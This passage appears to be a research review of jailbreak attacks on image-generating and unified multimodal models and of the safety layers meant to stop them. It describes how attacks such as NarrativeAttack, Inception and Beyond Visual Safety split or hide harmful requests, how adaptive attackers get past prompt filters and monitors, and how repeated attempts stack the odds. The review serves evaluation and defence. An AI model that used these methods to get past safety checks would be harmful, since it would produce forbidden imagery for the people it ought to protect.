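Wang and Huang (2026), in *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, tested whether an attacker can use a model's ability to draw against its ability to read, and vice versa. In the first direction, the attacker moves part of a harmful request out of the text and into a picture that the model itself draws. The model then answers a question that sounds harmless without the picture. Wang and Huang tried this on BAGEL and Janus-Pro with 1,688 requests from five collections.

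The study's most useful control divides the request the same way but leaves both parts as text. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the collections.

| Model and collection | Plain request | Divided, text only | Divided, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, AdvBench | 47.9% | 77.1% | 89.6% |
| Janus-Pro, AdvBench | 35.8% | 81.4% | 92.7% |
| BAGEL, SafeBench | 40.2% | 45.0% | 63.2% |
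| Janus-Pro, SafeBench | 29.0% | 47.0% | 59.0% |

On AdvBench, dividing the text produced 70 percent of the increase for BAGEL and 80 percent for Janus-Pro. The picture contributed much more on SafeBench, where it accounted for most of BAGEL's increase. It also added to the increase on the other three collections.

Some of the effect may come simply from including a picture. When Wang and Huang added an image of random noise to the plain AdvBench requests, the attack success rate rose from 35.8 to 53.5 percent on Janus-Pro and from 47.9 to 55.8 percent on BAGEL. An unrelated photograph also raised Janus-Pro's rate but lowered BAGEL's to 27.9 percent. Neither result depends on the model's ability to draw, since an attacker could upload such a picture.

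Wang and Huang call the link between reading and drawing a structural vulnerability. To show that the link is a vulnerability, they would have needed to replace the model's own picture with an equally good one from another generator. *The Plot Twist*, first released in September 2025, includes this comparison for a different attack, NarrativeAttack.

In NarrativeAttack, the model draws harmless scenes that together imply a harmful event without showing it. The pictures then serve as context for a harmful question in text. Guo and colleagues measured how often the answer was harmful, and also how often it was both harmful and relevant to the question. These are their results for the 520 requests in AdvBench:

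| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, attack | Harmful and relevant, plain | Harmful and relevant, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 12.9% | 94.6% | 4.8% | 72.6% |
| BAGEL | 38.1% | 92.3% | 13.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 88.3% | 0.0% | 42.0% |

The stricter measure is better because an attacker gains little from a harmful answer to some other question. It lowers the rates considerably, but a rise from 0 to 42 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash is still serious. The increase was much smaller for BAGEL on HarmBench, a second collection, where the rate of harmful and relevant answers rose from 40 to 47 percent.

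NarrativeAttack also had an advantage over the plain requests because it could try again with a modified version whenever a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, rated the answer as safe. The researchers used the same classifier to calculate the final rate of harmful answers, so part of the increase could come from repeated attempts guided by that classifier.

Guo and colleagues tested whether it matters which model draws the pictures by compressing the attack into a single message and swapping the images between models. On AdvBench, Janus-Pro gave harmful answers 85.0 percent of the time with its own pictures, 83.7 percent with BAGEL's and 85.4 percent with Stable Diffusion's. BAGEL gave harmful answers as often with Stable Diffusion's pictures as with its own. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, which can read pictures but not draw them, also gave harmful answers between 83 and 90 percent of the time.

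The pictures weren't always necessary. When written descriptions of the scenes replaced them, Janus-Pro's rate was 74.6 percent on AdvBench and 75.8 percent on HarmBench, the latter slightly higher than with words and pictures together.

Guo and colleagues do not claim that the weakness is unique to unified models. The attack succeeds mainly because of the implied story, and a model that draws only lets the attacker do everything in one conversation. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded against Janus-Pro 94.6 percent of the time over several messages and 85.0 percent of the time in the compressed version. But the two versions also differ in format, so this doesn't show that a model is more easily misled by its own pictures than by other people's.

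In a chat assistant, a generated picture can become risky after it has passed its own check. Guo and colleagues filtered the scene descriptions and the finished pictures separately, and the attack still worked most of the time. Filtering the whole conversation cut the attack's success rate to below 8 percent, mainly because the final message contained an example that the filter recognised as harmful. When they replaced that example with a harmless one, the attack succeeded 66 to 86 percent of the time despite the filter.

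### Using language skills to get worse pictures

In the second direction, Wang and Huang had the model's language side rewrite a request to make the description more explicit before the drawing began. They tested this only on sexual content, with 2,215 prompts. Three automatic tools classified the pictures: Q16, which detects inappropriate images in general; NudeNet, which detects nudity; and a small multimodal model.

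The results on the sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, depend heavily on the judge:

| Model and method | Q16 | NudeNet | Multimodal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, plain request | 18.5% | 12.8% | 66.7% |
| BAGEL, rewritten | 24.0% | 42.3% | 72.0% |
| Janus-Pro, plain request | 18.4% | 6.6% | 70.9% |
| Janus-Pro, rewritten | 25.5% | 25.4% | 72.7% |

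Rewriting the requests clearly increased visible nudity, but the multimodal judge had already rated most of the pictures from the plain requests as harmful. On a set of openly explicit prompts, the share it rated harmful fell slightly after rewriting, from 95.3 to 93.7 percent on BAGEL and from 97.4 to 97.1 percent on Janus-Pro. Both models already drew nearly everything they were asked to, so the attack could add little.

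SneakyPrompt, an older method that substitutes blocked words, did almost as well as the new attack against BAGEL, scoring 38.2 percent on NudeNet's measure for the I2P prompts. This makes it doubtful that the new attack needs a model's own language side. An outside language model could probably write equally explicit descriptions, but Wang and Huang did not test one with the same instructions.

The researchers also asked the models to plan the picture first, without asking for anything more explicit. On Janus-Pro, this lowered the share of unsafe pictures in every test. For the openly explicit prompts, the share fell from 97.4 to 81.0 percent according to the multimodal judge, and from 70.7 to 47.8 percent according to NudeNet. The researchers read the plans and found that they tended to use more neutral descriptions, so the model was softening the request much as a prompt rewriter can.

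Wang and Huang write that planning consistently reduced unsafe pictures, but in their BAGEL tests, all three judges recorded slight increases on the I2P prompts. Most of the other BAGEL results showed decreases. The safest conclusion is that the language side can make a picture tamer or more explicit, depending on the instructions it follows.

### Training a unified model to refuse pictures

Companies could try to fix these weaknesses during training, but there is little public evidence on how well this works. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found only one experiment, by Aerni and colleagues on Janus-Pro, that trained a unified model to refuse requests for pictures. It found no study that trained such a model to answer a harmful request with a harmless picture, and no test of whether learning to refuse in text changes which image tokens an autoregressive model chooses.

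*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* says earlier work found that how much knowledge transfers between drawing pictures and answering questions about them depends on the direction of transfer and the concept. Refusals are different from facts, but this finding gives developers some reason to expect that refusals will transfer unevenly too.

Aerni and colleagues suggest that models may need to visualise a concept explicitly while they reason. This could help with safety if a model made a rough picture, detected the forbidden subject in it and stopped. But they propose visualisation to fix the mismatch between drawing and describing, and did not test it as a safeguard.

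Chameleon is the only open unified model in Peng and colleagues' comparison that they list as safety-trained. It explicitly refused 98.5 percent of questions in which both the picture and the text were harmful. But it scored only 0.245 on a standard multiple-choice test about pictures, roughly what guessing among four answers would give. They attribute the low score to indiscriminate refusal, although poor reading of pictures could also explain it. The version they tested could not generate images, so these results don't show what it would have drawn.

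*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses what a model has learned about refusing in text to make multimodal models safer, which is related to this problem but doesn't solve it. It also reports that a neutral prompt weakened refusals in every model tested, which suggests refusals still depend heavily on wording.

*ShieldCLIP* (2026) is a successor to Safe-CLIP, the method that made generators worse at spelling both offensive and harmless words. Its training moves the numbers that represent an unsafe caption or picture towards those of a safe counterpart, and is meant to leave the numbers for safe material unchanged. A generator that relied on these numbers would tend to draw the safe version. This is redirection learned in training, but like the earlier fix for offensive words, it needs a separate text encoder, which Janus-Pro doesn't use to draw.

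## Which safety check stops which pictures, and at what cost?

Nobody has shown that training alone can reliably keep a generator from producing forbidden pictures, so companies depend on the checks around it. Every check misses some forbidden pictures. Adding a second check helps if it catches ones the first missed, but it can also block harmless pictures that the first let through.

### The two layers of Images 2.0

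The April 2026 test of Images 2.0 is the best public evidence on how the layers work together, because OpenAI recorded separately whether each layer would have stopped each policy-violating picture. The table shows the results.

| Share of violative pictures | Instant mode (685 pictures) | Thinking mode (464 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
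| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

Undetected violations made up about the same share of all attempts in both modes, at 0.87 percent in instant mode (27 of 3,112) and 0.84 percent in thinking mode (58 of 6,944). The last row alone makes thinking mode look about three times as risky, but thinking mode also drew far fewer violative pictures, which almost cancels out that difference.

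In thinking mode, the assistant responds to many obviously violating requests with harmless pictures, so the violations that remain are fewer but harder to catch. The prompt layer's catch rate was 29 percentage points lower in thinking mode, while the image layer's was only 10 points lower. This may be because the remaining requests seemed harmless but the violation was still visible in the picture.

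In the product, the prompt layer runs first. In instant mode, it would have stopped 529 of the 685 violations before the generator drew anything, and the image layer would have stopped another 129. In thinking mode, the prompt layer would have stopped 222 and the image layer 184, so nearly half of the catches would have come after the company had used computing power to generate the picture.

These rates have two weaknesses. OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly in thinking mode, so a single prompt may account for several of the 58 misses. In both modes, a grading model classified pictures as violative or not. If it misses the same kinds of violative pictures as the safety models, some are missing from the table and the true catch rates are lower.

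### Do both layers miss the same pictures?

If each layer's misses had nothing to do with the other's, the share of violative pictures that escaped both would be the product of their separate miss rates:

instant mode: (156/685) × (87/685) ≈ 2.9%

thinking mode: (242/464) × (107/464) ≈ 12.0%

The actual shares were 3.9 percent in instant mode and 12.5 percent in thinking mode. In instant mode, 27 pictures got through, compared with about 20 expected under independence, a difference at the edge of what chance would produce. In thinking mode, 58 got through, compared with 56 expected.

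In instant mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image layer missed (69 percent), not far below its rate for all violative pictures. The two layers therefore seem to fail for largely different reasons, probably because one checks the request and the other checks the picture.

This is a good argument for adding checks, as long as each new one uses different information. A third check that caught half of all violations, independently of the other two, would cut the 27 undetected pictures to about 14. A second image monitor trained on the same policy would probably catch far fewer of the 27, because it would tend to miss the same pictures as the first.

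False alarms also add up. If two checks each wrongly block 2 percent of allowed requests, and rarely the same ones, together they block almost 4 percent. The chat model's refusals had already shown in 2025 how much an extra check can hinder honest users.

Neither of the two 2026 cards discussed here gives a false-alarm rate for the layers. OpenAI could have calculated one from the Images 2.0 test, at least for difficult requests, by counting how many of the 2,427 harmless instant-mode pictures the checks would have blocked. The card's "safe output" score of 99.1 percent doesn't measure false alarms. It counts a harmless picture as a success even if the checks would have blocked it, so a system that blocked everything would score 100 percent.

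### Images 2.5, subject by subject

OpenAI tested both versions of its new model, Images 2.5, with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and reported how often the user would have seen such a picture. It repeated the test on Images 2.0.

| Subject | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
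| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political content | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The new versions look slightly safer overall, but OpenAI states that none of the differences in this table between them and Images 2.0 was statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes and calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be by chance. Even if the same system did better on every such prompt, there would have to be at least six of them to reach the usual 5 percent threshold (five give 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06, and six give 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03).

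Some of these percentages, such as those for extremism, mean little. The extremism results are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, with one failure for Images 2.0 and none for the new versions. The wrongdoing results are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, with six failures for Images 2.0, seven for Sunburst and eight for Flare.

With Sunburst, the checks blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, and about one prompt in 200 led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The checks blocked only 10.2 percent of the prompts about wrongdoing, and about one in 35 led to such a picture. Among the prompts that did not produce harmless pictures, the checks stopped over 99 percent of the sexual ones but only 78 percent of those about wrongdoing.

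These catch rates are approximate, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures. The gap is still plausible, because nudity is usually obvious in a picture, while wrongdoing may depend on what a document says or what somebody plans to do with it.

The share of instant-mode attempts on Images 2.0 that ended in an undetected violation was 0.87 percent in the April card and 1.64 percent in the September card. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards in between. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09 percent with the April figure would wrongly suggest that the newer model was less safe. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, so the figures for 2.5 shouldn't be applied to the current version.

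The security company White Circle tried to get several image models to produce forbidden nudity. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, it succeeded in 7.8 percent of its attacks on Flare and 3.3 percent of those on GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0. In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Flare did better than Images 2.0 on sexual content.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while White Circle's automated method searched for strategies that worked and counted an attack as successful if any of three pictures broke the rules. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) adds that the attack used a public API and freely available models, so ChatGPT's chat model may not have been involved.

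### When the attacker adapts to the checks

Inception, the multi-turn attack, also adapts to text filters by splitting any message they block into smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues tested it against several filters in their simulated assistant, apparently with their set of 30 requests.

| Checks in use | Average attack success | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (3 filters) | 45.3% | 40.0% to 48.7% |
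| Image only (6 filters) | 34.6% | 22.7% to 42.3% |
| Text and image (7 combinations) | 33.6% | 28.7% to 43.7% |

Image checks worked better on average because the generator had already combined the pieces in the picture, as in the drunk-driving cartoon. The check only has to detect what the picture contains, without inferring what the user intended.

The wording of a single request can reveal just as little. CybersecAsia reported on an investigation, covered by the BBC, in which slightly altered prompts led ChatGPT's image generator to produce violent and sexualised pictures that the prompts did not explicitly request.

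On average, adding a text check to an image check appears to lower Inception's success by just one percentage point. This slightly understates the benefit, because the combinations did not include LlavaGuard, the strongest image filter. Inception succeeded about 36.6 percent of the time against the image filters in the combinations when they were used alone, weighted by how often each appeared, so the text checks lowered its success by about three points. Chance probably affects these figures too, since two of the combinations let through more attacks than their image filter did alone.

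Even three points is a small gain compared with OpenAI's test, where the prompt layer caught more than two thirds of the instant-mode violations that the image layer had missed. The difference is probably that OpenAI's prompts did not change when a check blocked them, whereas Inception keeps dividing its messages until they pass the text filter. An attack like this makes the prompt layer mostly ineffective, so blocking depends almost entirely on the image layer.

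The independence calculation therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt. A prompt check is still worth having because it stops blunt requests cheaply, but a company can't assume it will catch the same share of requests from someone who has practised getting past it.

### Three proposed defences

Zhao and colleagues also tested defences designed for this kind of attack. Their memory scanner runs after the system combines the messages but before it draws the picture. It checks whatever the memory passes on, which may be the full conversation, a summary or a few retrieved messages. A second defence writes a caption for the finished picture and runs a text filter on the caption.

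| Defence | Attack success, 100 requests | Attack success, 30 requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text and image filters | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Memory scanner added | 27.7% | 21.3% |
| Captions instead of the image filter | 41.7% | 36.0% |
| Captions as well as the image filter | 26.7% | 24.7% |

The memory scanner was the most effective defence only on the smaller set, although the researchers call it their most effective without that qualification. On the larger set, captions added to the image filter worked slightly better than the scanner. Without that filter, captions made the attack more successful. A caption may leave out the detail that makes a picture forbidden, and the text filter then cannot recover it. The scanner and the captions might miss different attacks, but the study did not test them together.

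The third proposal was to look for odd language, because a scene reassembled from fragments may not read like normal prose. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)])

where each p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A predictable sentence scores low and a jumble scores high. The defence rejects a conversation whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

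Honest users also write in fragments. Somebody planning a birthday card might type "a fox in a hat", then "make it snow" and then "bigger hat". With a threshold of 400, the test flagged harmless conversations about as often as attacks, or more often, so it did no better than guessing. With a threshold of 1,000, it flagged attacks more often than harmless conversations but missed more than 80 percent of the attacks.

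This comparison may be a little unfair to the method, because the team imitated ordinary users by cutting harmless prompts into pieces with Inception's own procedure. Real users may write more connected sentences, which would produce fewer false alarms. But a company could hardly use a test that flags harmless prompts because they are typed casually.

### Checking the meaning of a whole conversation

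Checking the finished picture works less well when the harm is spread over several pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu et al., 2026) gives an example from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the next, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each picture shows a fairly ordinary scene, but together they convey an antisemitic accusation.

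The researchers adapted 55 stories, most of them hateful, into sequences of two to five harmless-looking picture requests. They tested each story in two languages and three drawing styles on five models from Google and OpenAI, running every combination three times for a total of 4,950 sessions. Depending on the model, only 2.2 to 6.2 percent of sessions ended with any picture missing. Human annotators judged 80.4 to 99.0 percent of the completed stories hateful.

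Existing detectors missed many hateful stories even when they received all of a story's pictures together. The test contained 969 hateful stories and 990 harmless ones with similar characters and settings. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 7.3 percent of the hateful stories and Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4 percent. The best detector, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 67.5 percent.

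The same Google model did much better as a monitor during the conversation. Before each new picture, it received every request so far and checked whether a hateful story was emerging. It stopped 97.3 percent of the hateful stories and wrongly stopped 1.82 percent of the harmless ones. This part of the test used only 110 stories of each kind, so the 1.82 percent represents two stories.

A user can also start with an uploaded picture, so the monitor has no record of how it was made. Given the uploaded picture and all the later requests, the monitor caught 92.6 percent of the 969 hateful stories and raised no false alarms on the 990 harmless ones.

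Platforms where people share pictures usually don't have the conversation that produced them. For these platforms, Leng and colleagues had the Google model describe the whole story before judging it. When all the pictures were on one sheet, this raised the model's catch rate from 66.7 to 80.2 percent and lowered false alarms from 3.1 to 0.3 percent. Describing a picture in words had failed as a replacement for the image filter against Inception. It may have worked here because the meaning of a story is easier to put into words than a visual detail.

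Images 2.6 also makes its animations from a sheet of pictures. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) explains that the model draws the frames in sequence as a "sprite sheet", which then plays as a loop. If OpenAI runs an image check on the sheet, the check could examine the whole sequence at once.

One likely reason the memory scanner stopped so few of Inception's attacks is that it relied on OpenAI's moderation tool to judge them, while Leng and colleagues used a general language model instructed to consider the whole story. The hateful stories were also written in advance and never changed in response to the monitor, whereas Inception could make a limited number of further attempts. An attacker who keeps trying might therefore get past the monitor more often than 2.7 percent of the time.

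Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate would stop many harmless conversations in a widely used consumer product. If one conversation in 10,000 builds a hateful story, then out of a million conversations, a monitor with the rates from the first test would stop 97 of the 100 hateful ones and about 18,000 harmless ones. The true number of false alarms would probably be much lower, because the harmless stories in the test closely resembled hateful ones and most conversations do not. A company therefore needs to test a monitor on ordinary use before allowing it to end conversations automatically.

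### What account review can add

A person who keeps trying will eventually get past checks that work almost every time. In the Images 2.0 test, each instant-mode attempt had a 0.87 percent chance of ending in an undetected violation. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0087)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 58%

In those 100 attempts, the checks would also catch about 21 pictures that violate policy. A single catch doesn't prove bad intent, but a reviewer can notice a pattern in 21 from one account. Account review can discourage persistent attackers, even though it comes too late to stop the first picture.

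Thinking mode barely changes the chance of success in 100 attempts, but it leaves less evidence. The checks would catch only about six violative pictures in those attempts, because the assistant quietly turns most of the other requests into harmless ones. A company that relies on account review would benefit from recording those requests too.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for the language model GPT-5.6 describes automated monitoring across conversations, which can reveal unsafe behaviour that no single message would show. OpenAI's system cards for image generation describe offline review specifically for biological risks. They don't report how many flagged requests lead to a suspension, or how often OpenAI suspends someone by mistake.

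The steps are clearer for child sexual abuse material, which every layer blocks. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that ChatGPT removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police.

Stepwise penalties like these would also make sense for less serious violations, because an honest user flagged by mistake would lose access for a day instead of losing their account. A horror illustrator, for example, may trigger many more checks than most people without wanting anything forbidden. But a determined attacker can open a new account, and somebody who uses another company's app may be one of thousands of people whose requests come through a single API customer.

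### What provenance marks can and can't do

Once a picture has left the chat, the provider can no longer block it but can still help people find out where it came from. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks for the SynthID watermark and for metadata that follows the C2PA standard and can record which tool made the file and when.

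Like the prompt and image layers, the two marks fail in different circumstances. Metadata can carry more detail than the watermark, but a file can lose it. The watermark may survive some edits, and OpenAI notes that it may still provide a signal after someone removes the metadata. The developer tool reports each mark separately, and in a sample result published by OpenAI, it finds the metadata but not the watermark.

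Neither C2PA metadata nor a SynthID watermark stops a prohibited picture from being made or shared. These marks help only if somebody checks for them. A newspaper might do so before publishing a photograph, but most people scrolling through social media will not. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that the marks also do nothing about pictures from tools that don't use them. A picture without a mark may therefore be a real photograph, a generated picture that has lost its marks, or a picture from a tool that never added them.

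## Why do published success rates run from one percent to ninety-eight?

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, 1.09 percent of the hostile prompts led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. Eight months earlier, *Beyond Visual Safety* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) reported a 98.2 percent success rate against GPT-5. Both figures could be correct. OpenAI sent a fixed list of prompts to its own new model and counted the forbidden pictures that got past every check. Yu and colleagues collected requests that GPT-5 refused, then tried to overcome those refusals with an attack built for the purpose.

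### A test made of refused requests

Yu and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had overstated how well jailbreaks work. They found that GPT-5 would draw general violence, illegal activities, discrimination and offensive gestures when asked directly. A study that includes such requests counts images as jailbreak successes even though anyone could have got them without a jailbreak.

They therefore chose subjects that GPT-5 consistently refused: bloody violence, drug use, pornography, bloody self-harm, arson and gun violence. They took requests from earlier studies and made them harsher. GPT-5 refused all 110 of these when asked directly.

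The team then compared their own attack, which hides the forbidden meaning in an uploaded image, with two older methods. One replaces sensitive words with neutral ones, and the other, Chain-of-Jailbreak, edits a harmless picture step by step.

| Method | GPT-5 | "Gemini 1.5 Flash" |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 1.80% | 36.63% |
| Chain-of-Jailbreak | 3.60% | 54.95% |
| Beyond Visual Safety | 98.18% | 95.45% |

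Chain-of-Jailbreak succeeded with 86 percent of a sample of requests on GPT-4o when Wang and colleagues first tested it, but with only 3.6 percent in Yu and colleagues' retest. Differences in the requests and products may explain part of the drop, since most of Wang and colleagues' requests were for slogans and they tested the products of 2024. They also had at least four edit sequences for each request, while Yu and colleagues don't state how many they tried. Researchers may also put less work into a rival's method than into their own. Easy requests can't explain the drop, because both teams kept only requests that their target services refused.

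The Gemini column has a different problem, because Yu and colleagues selected the requests by GPT-5's refusals alone and give no rate for plain requests on Gemini. Gemini might have drawn some of these pictures without any jailbreak, and the new set of requests was meant to avoid counting such pictures as successes. This weakens their conclusion that Gemini resists changes of wording less well than GPT-5 does.

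The requests cover only six subjects, with nothing on forged documents or election lies. This is a bigger limitation than the set's small size, because a result of 108 successes out of 110 still has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 94 to 99.5 percent.

The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. Three of the four rates for the older methods match a set of 111 requests, not 110, and the 98.21 percent in the paper's abstract matches 112. The set seems to have changed size between tests, but the differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

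### What the percentage is a share of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies often compare success rates across targets without accounting for how many attempts each target received. In one published comparison of attacks on a text model, a new method scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent, but the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the older one had a single answer.

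Image studies differ in the same way. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports results from 150 attempts per attack type, using various prompts, so its rates are percentages of attempts. The table shows the rules used to calculate some of the other figures.

| Test | Share of what | Attempts | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Fixed hostile prompts | Apparently one per prompt | Automated labels | 1.09% |
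| Zhao and colleagues, simulated assistant | Forbidden requests | Several, up to a query limit | GPT-4o | 32.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Edit sequences | One per sequence | Three people | 62.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Forbidden requests | Several sequences per request | Three people | 86% |
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 | Forbidden requests | Repeated until success or a limit | GPT-5 | 95–97% |
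| Yu and colleagues, GPT-5 | Requests GPT-5 had refused | Not stated | Two AI models | 98.18% |

These studies even define "harmful picture" differently. UnifiedAttack's 97.6 percent success rate on GPT-4o, for example, came from scoring a text and its picture together.

Including acceptable requests in a test can raise the success rate even without an attack, because each one the model answers counts as a success, even though the model was right to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful text prompts and found some that break no reasonable rule, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten prompts in the political category, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

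A study needs to report how often plain requests succeed. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, the divide-and-conquer attack DACA succeeded 28 percent of the time on GPT Image 1.5, but plain requests succeeded 24 percent of the time. All the rates in that test are even percentages, as they would be with 50 requests, so DACA probably succeeded on two more requests than plain prompting did.

Rates for plain requests also vary between studies. Xie and colleagues found that Nano Banana Pro fulfilled 12 percent of plain requests from AdvBench, while *Reading Between the Pixels* reports 26 percent for the same model and collection. The two studies may have used different parts of the collection, and their judges may have applied different standards.

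### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

Xie and colleagues' tests on GPT-Image-2 show how much an attacker can gain by adapting to one system. Plain requests for harmful text inside pictures never succeeded. When they prepared prompts on another company's model and sent them to GPT-Image-2 unchanged, between 57 and 68 percent worked. Their attack reached 62 percent without feedback, and the full version, which revised its prompts based on the results, reached 95 percent.

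OpenAI's 2026 tests are closer to the unchanged prompts than to the full attack, because the company apparently did not revise its prompts after a refusal. Its figure is useful for comparing two versions of a product on the same prompts, but much less useful for predicting what a persistent attacker could do.

Adapting isn't always necessary, and repeated attempts can add little when a method nearly always works the first time. *DMN* (2026) reports that its method got GPT Image 1 and Nano Banana to generate over 90 percent of the requested harmful pictures on the first attempt. Another 3 to 7 percent or so took two to five attempts.

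OpenAI's own tests may also have become narrower. The 2025 tests included human testers' whole conversations, which captured some of the testers' persistence. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 refer only to "prompts" and don't specify whether any requests were spread over several messages. If every prompt was a single message, the 1.09 percent excludes multi-message attacks such as Inception, which succeeded with 48 percent of requests on an earlier ChatGPT system.

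### What happens after fifty attempts

At 1.09 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0109)⁵⁰ ≈ 42%

This calculation fits a person who picks 50 prompts at random from a list like OpenAI's and would accept any forbidden picture. It may not fit someone who wants one particular picture, because OpenAI measured how many different prompts succeeded and did not publish how often the same prompt succeeds when repeated.

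Two systems can both have a 1.09 percent success rate but respond differently to repeated attempts. In one, every prompt has a 1.09 percent chance of working on each attempt, so trying it 50 times gives a 42 percent chance of at least one success. In the other, 1.09 percent of prompts always work and the rest never do, so repeating a prompt changes nothing.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities with two parameters, a and b. The average chance is a/(a + b). The share of requests that succeed within N attempts is then

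1 − b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

With a = 0.1 and b = 9.07, the average is still 1.09 percent, but only about 17 percent of requests succeed at least once in 50 attempts. These values are illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how the chance of success varies between its prompts.

Differences between requests can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In a test on the text model GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

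Some harmful answers appear only after a request is repeated many times. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open text model. None got a harmful answer on the first attempt. After 100 attempts at each, half of the requests had received a harmful answer according to one of their automated judges, and about 42 percent according to an informal check by hand.

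In Yu and colleagues' test, the older methods got GPT-5 to produce two and four of the 110 pictures. Repeating the plain requests might have done as well here too, but they don't report trying it. Their own method's 98 percent is far too high to explain this way, unless they made a great many attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N rate, which counts a success if any of N attempts works, makes sense only if the attempts differ. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 50 repetitions amount to one attempt. The paper recommends checking how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

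Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that repeated attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome. One input they show produced a harmful picture in each of five trials. When their attack failed on two requests, they tried a simplified version several times, and it failed every time. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

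The attacker may also lose the account before reaching 50 attempts. In OpenAI's test, the checks on Sunburst, a version of Images 2.5, blocked 21.9 percent of the prompts. At that rate, they would block about 11 of 50 similar attempts, enough for a company to suspect deliberate misuse.

Suppose a company suspended every account after its third blocked request. If attempts were otherwise independent, the chance of getting a forbidden picture first would be

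1 − (0.219 / (0.219 + 0.0109))³ ≈ 14%

OpenAI has not published such a rule for pictures in general, but the example shows that enforcement can matter more than slightly better checks.

### Who decides that a picture is harmful

Nguyen and colleagues also had several judges assess the same attack, which translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0 percent. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were put it at 2.7 percent. For one of the three text models tested, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed merely translated the request back into English.

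DACA's high rates from 2023 have a similar weakness, because they counted prompts that passed the filters.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's mistakes affect the result. If s is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. This happens, for instance, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on one system, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other.

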